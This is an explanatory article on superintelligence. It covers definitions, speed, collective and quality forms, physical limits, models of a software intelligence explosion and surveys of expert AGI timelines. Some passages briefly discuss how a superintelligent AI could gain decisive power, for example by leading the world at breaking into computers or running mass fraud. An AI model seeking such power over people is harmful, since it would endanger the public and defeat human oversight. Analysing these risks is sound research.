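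The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the newer word, "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains "in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. "Practically every" is a little looser than Good's "all", so a superintelligence need not surpass humans in every field. Bostrom also left open whether it is conscious and what form it takes. It could be one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue.

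Both men compared the machine with individual people. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), instead requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. The comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably do better, in a tenth of the time or less. The experts' time and technology are limited because otherwise they could build a superintelligence of their own and have it do the task.

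In an April 2026 policy paper quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". What this requires depends on which AI assists them. If people can consult the superintelligence itself, they can match it by copying its answers, so it outperforms them only when their own contributions make the result worse. Chess has roughly reached that point, since a grandmaster who overrules a top program usually picks a weaker move.

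### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms such a system could take. One, speed superintelligence, can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, as EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* summarises it. A mind as able as a good lawyer but running 100 times faster than a person would finish an eight-hour day's work in about five minutes and a 40-year career in under five months. A ten-second wait for a colleague's answer would feel like almost 17 minutes. Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, notes that such a mind might cope with the slow outside world by living in a virtual one.

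Physics seems to allow speedups much larger than 100 times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about 100 times a second. Even if one neural signal took a thousand transistor steps in a row, a digital mind could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This is a rough estimate of what is possible, and it doesn't cover how to build such a mind or what it would cost to run.

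Bostrom's 1998 definition measures superintelligence against the best human brains, so speed alone may not be enough to meet it. A typical mind might never come up with general relativity, even with a century to think.

An EA Forum entry defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. An example would be a million coordinated copies of an AI trained as an expert engineer. Copying the software also copies what it has learned, so the developer could train one engineer and have a million the same afternoon. Genewein and colleagues add that copies could share new experience directly and stop or restart as demand changed.

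How much a million copies would speed up a project depends on how well the work divides. If a share s of the job has to happen in sequence, N workers finish it faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use for machines with many processors, the steps of a task that must be done in sequence limit how much extra copies of an AI can speed it up. If those steps take 5% of the time one copy needs, a million copies finish just under 20 times sooner than one. They could check a million contracts almost a million times faster, because each contract is a separate job. Copies of one expert also share that expert's blind spots, whereas a human team benefits from people who know different things.

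The history of science gives some idea of how well larger groups do, though the evidence is poor. In the discussion below Grace's guide, Phil Goetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed organisation, since scientists cannot read or absorb most of what their colleagues produce. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said instead that the problems had become harder. The first experiments needed a few wires and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable result required several perfectly clean layers in exactly the right positions. Goetz had not published his data, and recent advances may be undercounted because people can take decades to recognise their importance. A million engineers who were copies with shared memories would avoid much of the organisational problem,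 but they would still run out of easy discoveries.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and some groups of copies have extra training in particular tasks. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

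The third form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* puts it. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals. Neither a chimpanzee with 100 times as long to study nor a group of a million chimpanzees would learn algebra.

A convincing example of superintelligent thinking is hard to give, because people could not follow it. In biology, for instance, people study the chemistry of a cell one pathway at a time because they can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. A mind that could hold thousands of interacting reactions together might see at once that a liver drug will damage the heart, but have no explanation short enough for a person to take in. Doctors could test the prediction without ever understanding the reason for it. The Lean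 proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 is a weaker example, because a person can check each of its steps.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but could all eventually do the same things, because any one of them could build the other two. Quality superintelligence seems the most likely to succeed at this, because a fast but otherwise ordinary mind might get stuck on the research, as people do.

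### Superhuman skill in some fields

Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, because each is superhuman in only one domain. An AI that outperforms all mathematicians but not all managers or diplomats is a better test of the definition, since current systems are heading that way. It would not qualify as superintelligence either, because Good required superiority in all intellectual activities and Bostrom explicitly included social skills.

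It is less clear whether the AI would count as superintelligent if it also outperformed managers and diplomacy were the only field where humans were still better. None of these definitions gives a number for "practically every" or "virtually all", or specifies how to count fields. Management employs far more people than mathematics, so it would carry much more weight if fields were counted by jobs, but the same weight if each subject counted once.

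Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to measuring minds in this way. He argues that no one has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. The objection matters little when a system beats every person at every task, because no common scale is needed to decide who is ahead. It matters more in mixed cases like the mathematician, where deciding who is ahead requires weighing a proof against a peace treaty.

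The opposite case is a system that equals the best experts in every field but surpasses none of them. No person has come close to such breadth. The system would not meet Good's definition, but Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. It could, for example, spot a connection between tax law and protein chemistry that specialists in the two fields would never have discussed.

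An AI may not need to be superintelligent to have decisive power. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. The example is imperfect, since smallpox and local allies contributed greatly to the Spanish victories. Still, an AI that led the world in breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it were very bad at diplomacy.

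### Whether organisations already qualify

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. Large organisations can already do things that no individual could, as Airbus does when it designs an airliner, builds it and gets it certified. But Bostrom argued that they are not intellects, which is partly a matter of how one uses the word, and that they do many things much worse than a single brain. His example was that you cannot have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

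Grace gives the example of Target, the American retailer. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can step in at once, but the employee is doing the thinking, not the company. The company may have been cleverer than any individual when it set up its procedures, but that could have taken months or years. A million copies of one engineer could pool what they notice within seconds, which a company of people cannot do.

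Organisations are also limited by what their members can understand. A committee can divide up a long report, but an idea that is too hard for every member is usually too hard for the committee as a whole. Organisations are therefore weak evidence about quality superintelligence, but much better evidence about collective superintelligence.

Under the standard that Genewein and colleagues use, a superintelligence has to outperform organisations, so the question doesn't arise. Thirty thousand experts working for ten years do 300,000 person-years of work. A million of the AI geniuses Amodei describes, working at ten times human speed, would do the same amount in about 11 days. They would finish the project that quickly only if the work could be divided almost perfectly among them and they never had to wait for anything outside the datacentre.

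### Limits on any intellect

Some problems need more computation than any mind could do. A modern encryption key can be a random string of 256 bits, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Suppose a conventional computer, running at three degrees above absolute zero, used only the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information for each guess. Trying every key would still take more than ten billion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Greater intelligence would not help with guessing a random key, but it could help with finding a flaw in the encryption method or persuading somebody to hand over the key.

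Genewein and colleagues note that results about computational hardness often concern the worst case. There are more than 10⁷⁹ possible round trips through 60 cities, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest one for every possible map. Yet in 2006 mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. There are also stricter, logical limits. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

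Chaos limits prediction because small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives the example of a ball whose position becomes about five times more uncertain each time it hits a disk. After n bounces, an initial uncertainty δ has grown to about δ × 5ⁿ, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Somebody who knew the starting position only to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of the ball after three or four bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

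The weather is also chaotic. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that, beyond about ten days, simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages do. A superintelligence could improve on today's forecasts, but it could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next year. It might still predict averages well, and Heninger and Johnson accept that it could find patterns people have missed.

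They also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate. This would offer some protection against precise, long-term control of one person, but a fraud aimed at a million people can succeed without predicting which of them will reply.

*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that arguments from chaos can imply that human planning should fail too, yet people make plans that work in the same chaotic world. One can also avoid or suppress chaos. For example, a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings unpredictably, but a fast enough vibration will hold it upright.

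Experiments take physical time. Suppose a new drug needs five years of research and paperwork and five years of watching patients. A mind 100 times faster would cut the first part to 18 days, but the drug would still take just over five years. Amodei expects intelligence to eventually get around some of these delays, such as by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells. A superintelligence could also run many trials at once, or choose drugs so well that fewer trials failed. It could not learn what a drug does to people over 20 years by watching them for two, unless it found an early sign that reliably predicted the later effects.

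Some of the data a superintelligence would need do not exist. Only seven of Sophocles' more than 100 plays survive complete. A superintelligence might write a brilliant imitation of a lost one, but it could not recover the words. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help there mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

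Even infinite computing power would not remove this limit. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score on the formula for intelligence that he and Legg proposed. It treats every environment in the formula as a possible world and updates the probability of each as evidence comes in. Nobody can build AIXI, and it would still have to try things to find out which world it was in.

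### What the limits leave possible

None of these limits is set at the human level. AI Impacts calls the highest skill that any intellect could reach at a task the ceiling, and what matters is how close people already are to it. People have reached the ceiling at noughts and crosses. The ceiling for predicting pinball after a dozen bounces is so low that nobody can do well. Many tasks that people care about, such as designing medicines, writing software and running a company, probably lie between these extremes. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a review of research on human expertise, found real limits to prediction but concluded that AI could still improve substantially on people.

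Superintelligence does not require omniscience, as chess illustrates. The game has far too many positions for any computer to examine them all, and nobody knows whether White can force a win. But programs have beaten the world's best players for about two decades, because they only have to choose better moves than a person does.

Genewein and colleagues write that it is hard to tell from the general limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. The answers depend on details of cells and brains that biologists have not yet worked out.

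## Whether general intelligence would soon lead to superintelligence

Even if superintelligence is physically possible, it could arrive decades after AGI. The main reason to expect a shorter gap is Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

### The argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an explicit argument. Applied to AI research, it has four premises:

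1. AI will match human AI researchers.
2. It will then improve AI.
3. Each improvement will make the next one easier or faster.
4. No bottleneck will stop the process before it reaches superintelligence.

If all four hold, superintelligence follows soon after AGI. By "soon" Chalmers meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would be reasonable too.

Chalmers argues that AI can match people because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. The premise requires AI to match people only at AI research, so an AI that loses money running a shop could still satisfy it. An AI that equalled the median professional at everything might not, because leading AI companies hire researchers who are far better than the median.

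Whether AI would then improve AI depends on how people built it. Chalmers notes that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to create anything more intelligent. Machine learning offers a way to do so because developers can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Chalmers's version, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If instead a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain would be only about 21%, even over endless generations.

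Chalmers also allowed for "defeaters", such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision to stop by people or the AI systems themselves. He thought such a decision was the most likely.

The argument requires only some ability that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and programming is an obvious candidate. Brock denies that intelligence is a single quantity, but the argument does not depend on its being one.

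### A model of self-improving software

Economists who study the argument usually analyze software efficiency instead of intelligence. Efficiency doubles when researchers can get the same results with half the computing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. The outcome depends mainly on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

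Each doubling of efficiency has two effects. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. If twice as many researchers do twice as much research, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2, the research needed grows by a factor of 1.78 each time, so each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. At r = 0.8 it grows by a factor of 2.38, and each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long. The table gives the time in months if the first doubling takes six.

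| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Fifth | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Tenth | 28.5 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All ten together (about 1,000-fold) | 148 | 60 | 38 |

Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The difference is small at first, but after two years software would be about 31 times as efficient at r = 1.2 and between nine and ten times as efficient at r = 0.8.

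The starting pace matters too. Forethought estimates that a doubling takes roughly six months with human researchers. The computers that train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. It guesses that with that many AI researchers, a doubling might take only a month or two. Even at r = 0.7, a first doubling of one month would lead to roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year. But the first AI that can do the work might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, in which case ten million copies would equal only a few thousand people.

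At r = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 55 months, a sign that the model no longer describes anything real. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) cites a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

The extrapolation becomes implausible well before it reaches infinity. By the 40th doubling, each doubling would take about two days, and software would be a trillion times as efficient as at the start. A company could then train a model like GPT-3 with about one arithmetic operation for each of its 300 billion training tokens, which is hardly enough to read them. Software must have a limit to what it can get out of a fixed set of chips, and r must fall to zero as software approaches that limit. Nobody knows where the limit is. Forethought sees no reason for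 it to be just above the human level, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science.

### Diminishing returns

Thorstad disputes the premise that each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder no matter who looks for them.

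One of his main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to maintain that pace grew 18-fold. This implies a high value of r, even though it sounds like good evidence against an explosion. Chips doubled about 21 times in those 43 years while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around five. Forethought reports similar figures, about five for graphics chips and seven for computing hardware in general. Research can become steadily harder and still accelerate, as long as each improvement adds enough researchers. Better chips did not themselves add researchers, so a high r never led to an explosion.

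Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is stronger. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. In his view, a fairly small difference in ability explains why Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with skill at design, since plenty of people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did.

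He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the units. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by about ten. Chalmers had conceded that his argument would fail on some measures of intelligence and succeed on others.

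A better test is to estimate r from data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in several fields. Forethought gives Epoch AI's central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4.

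Forethought raises these figures to between 1 and 4, because progress includes new abilities as well as greater efficiency. It then lowers them to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and the final range includes both a clear intelligence explosion and a clear slowdown in progress.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI produced some of the estimates but are sceptical of them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they point out that counting papers on language misses ideas from elsewhere. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, borrowed an important component from work on image recognition. They therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing given two-thirds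 of the weight, its research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r just below 1. But this method leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so the true value of r may be higher.

### Chips and experiments

The main objection to the premise that no bottleneck will intervene is that AI research needs chips as well as people. Researchers test ideas by training models, and an explosion in software would multiply the number of researchers without adding chips.

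Suppose research output is proportional to K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is computing power for experiments and L is the number of researchers. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling the researchers alone raises it by 26%. The relevant value of r is then a third of the original estimate. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this adjustment brings all their estimates below 1.

Their formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. This number measures how well researchers can replace computing. When σ is above 1, a company short of chips can keep going by adding researchers. When σ is near zero, more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers.

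*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies, using data on wages and research computing. In its baseline model, researchers and computing were strong substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When the paper accounted for the rising cost of experiments on models as large as the best current ones, σ dropped to about zero. The data are limited, so neither figure is very reliable, but the contrast shows that the disagreement is about whether results from small experiments carry over to large models. If they do, AI researchers can do a great deal with a fixed stock of chips.

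The evidence is mixed. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. More efficient software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, and better researchers waste fewer experiments on bugs. But the historical estimates of r come from years when chips were becoming plentiful. Each increase in scale may have given researchers easy discoveries that only worked at that scale. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would no longer get these discoveries.

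A shortage of chips could also leave room for a lot of acceleration before it stopped an explosion. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a version of the formula in which σ is about 0.83, so that researchers replace computing fairly well but never completely. Research output there is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.2

if the two inputs have equal weight. As L grows without limit, its term vanishes, and output rises to 2⁵ = 32 times its starting level. Davidson gives a ceiling of about 30. A 30-fold speedup would turn a six-month doubling into one of about six days, until diminishing returns slowed it again.

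Ho and Whitfill want to replace some of this theory with experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and see who finds better algorithms. It could also test whether algorithms found in small training runs still help in very large ones, though that would take enough computing power to train a leading model, which few organisations have.

### The time research takes

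Pretraining a leading model can take months. If every new generation of AI researchers needed a training run that long, doubling times could not shrink to weeks and then days.

Forethought replies that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to save time. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, the company could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain for building a better model. It could also improve the scaffold or fine-tune an existing model, which is much quicker. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that very fast explosions became less likely in the AI Futures Project's model when it was changed so that software improvements take effect only after training.

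Some work, such as training runs, has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models ignore this limit, so that in them enough researchers can make progress at any speed. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

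Amdahl's law treats the sequential share of a job as fixed, but Trammell lets it change because better tools allow more people, or more copies of an AI, to work at once. An accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test many changes together, and software that coordinates teams of agents does something similar for AI research. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusion about r holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion comes later, or growth speeds up once and then stays steady.

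Copies of one AI can exchange knowledge easily, but they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the tools for dividing up research improve. Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually, but thinks past growth rates are a poor guide to when it will happen.

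### Partial automation

The r model assumes that AI does all the research. In practice, AI will take over some tasks before others, and the remaining tasks could slow overall progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

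Neither can replace the other in this model. If AI research includes some tasks that only people can do, even a billion copies of the AI will have to wait for people to finish those tasks. And if AI can do every task but the company can run only a few hundred copies, automation adds little. Standard models leave this out because they treat researchers as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

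An explosion requires the returns on both kinds of progress to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI research labour doubles when total research effort doubles, much like r. Capability returns measure how quickly the limit set by human-only tasks rises. Tadepalli estimated the capability figure from METR's time horizons and took the rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies:

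| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only slightly above. In simulations that drew each uncertain number at random, an explosion followed 49% of the time. It happened in none of the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the 20% with the fastest.

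Tadepalli's model leaves out computing shortages and purchases of new chips, so the 49% is not an overall probability of an explosion. A shortage of computing for training or experiments would lower the figure. Companies will probably keep buying chips, which would raise it.

Efficiency is hard to measure, and estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten. One simple measure is the amount of computing needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms had cut this amount 700-fold by 2026, halving it about every nine months. This measure leaves out most of what newer models can do.

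Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives AI models a single score for general ability. They calculate that progress would accelerate by itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, but it has been rising, so they do not rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

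Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, even full automation does not produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find too quickly. Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion without ever reaching full automation, because the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking.

### How much AI research AI does

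The 9% figure is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which vary widely. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, while a METR study measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considers its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

Coding is also only part of research, so faster coding speeds up research by less. Lifland and colleagues cite a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI makes all AI research labour, including coding, about 1.7 times as productive. That could be consistent with a larger speedup in coding alone. If coding took up half of a researcher's time, making it four times as fast would make the whole job 1.6 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

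OpenAI's automated "research intern" carries out well-defined tasks, but people at the company still decide which ideas to pursue. That choice matters more if chips are the bottleneck, because an AI that only writes code faster will just lengthen the queue of experiments for the same computers. If one experiment in ten currently leads to a useful improvement, an AI that chose ideas well enough to raise that to one in five would double the rate of progress without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues list a "lack of taste" in research among the things that could leave AI waiting for people.

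Outsiders cannot closely track how much AI speeds up AI research, because each company publishes different statistics on it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research by AI the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that governments revisit their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. The companies are best placed to measure AI's contribution to their research, but competition and fear of regulation give them reason to keep the numbers private.

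### From better AI research to superintelligence

Even an explosion in software efficiency might not produce superintelligence. Ho and Whitfill observe that most models of such an explosion describe an increase in the number of AIs rather than the increase in intelligence that most people imagine. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, for example, would probably have little effect on the world.

Greater efficiency helps make models smarter, because a company can use the compute it saves to train a better model on the same chips. Ten doublings of efficiency are equivalent to about 1,000 times as much training compute. If OpenAI's scaling result from 2020 still held, that would cut a language model's prediction error by about 29%. It is hard to say what new abilities would follow. GPT-2 mostly babbled, and GPT-3, which was essentially a larger version of it, could write working computer code, but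 nobody has a formula for predicting whether a 29% cut would let a model, say, outperform thousands of human experts.

AI might also become much better at the tasks involved in improving AI while its other abilities improve slowly, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues consider. Chalmers raised the same problem in 2010 and answered that a system could be poor at something and still be good at designing systems that do it well. His answer is plausible for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and generate as much practice as the system needs. It is less convincing for medicine or diplomacy, where even an excellent designer of AI would need data from trials and negotiations that take years.

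## When experts and forecasters expect AGI

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. They differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently, but forecasters also know different things, and some have money at stake.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it expanded to six publication venues and emailed 18,459 working addresses. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people, or 15%, responded.

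Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist, and others estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. AI Impacts told the HLMI group to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their answers are therefore conditional forecasts.

| Survey | Respondents | Median for HLMI | Median for FAOL |
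|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2016 medians come from a prediction-market page, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*. The HLMI date hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and recruiting from more venues also changed who answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 results.

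AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then the answers were well over a year old, which is a long time in this field.

The 2023 respondents thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow HLMI quickly. Asked to assume that HLMI existed, they gave a median 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of it, and a 60% chance within 30 years.

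Only 15% of the people invited responded, so those who did may not have been representative. AI Impacts offered each person $50, and its *FAQ* says the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers. Some groups still responded less often than others. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. The wording of the questions had a much larger effect.

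### How the wording changes the answer

The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in 2023 probably came largely from the wording of the two questions. A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of happening, and the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a given number of years.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median was 20 years away, or 2043. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or 2063. Asking the question differently therefore moved the answer by two decades. For FAOL, people who named a year put the 50% point 70 years away, while those who gave probabilities gave it a 10%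 chance within 50 years.

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then averages the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The average for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047. Averaging the years instead would give absurd results, such as a mean of about 784,000 years for a 50% chance of FAOL, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

The choice of average still affects the forecast. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two attempts to ask about the same thing, so he combines the answers and takes the median probability for each year. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, but is much more confident that people should stop reporting a single year. A quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave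 it more than a 60% chance.

He also found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity than the FAOL one. That date, 2047, is the earlier of two answers from the same survey, and few individual researchers may have had it in mind. Grace herself writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. They are better evidence that the field is split, with a good share of researchers taking AGI within a couple of decades seriously and a good share not.

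### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

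For this survey, AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in "every primarily non-physical occupation", across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

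Because the comparison is with workers in 2025, workers cannot make the test harder by using AI themselves. The word "every" makes the test hard, since a system that outperformed lawyers, programmers and accountants but not diplomats would fail. A footnote gives a different standard, under which the system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This standard compares the system with better workers and leaves out cost.

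The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to read this as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. The overall chance is lower:

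0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

By the same calculation, the chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, the chance would reach 50% around 2057, when the conditional figure is 62.5%.

These figures are approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
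|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three experts' own overall forecasts is 25%. With other answers, multiplying the medians could give a figure that is too low. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

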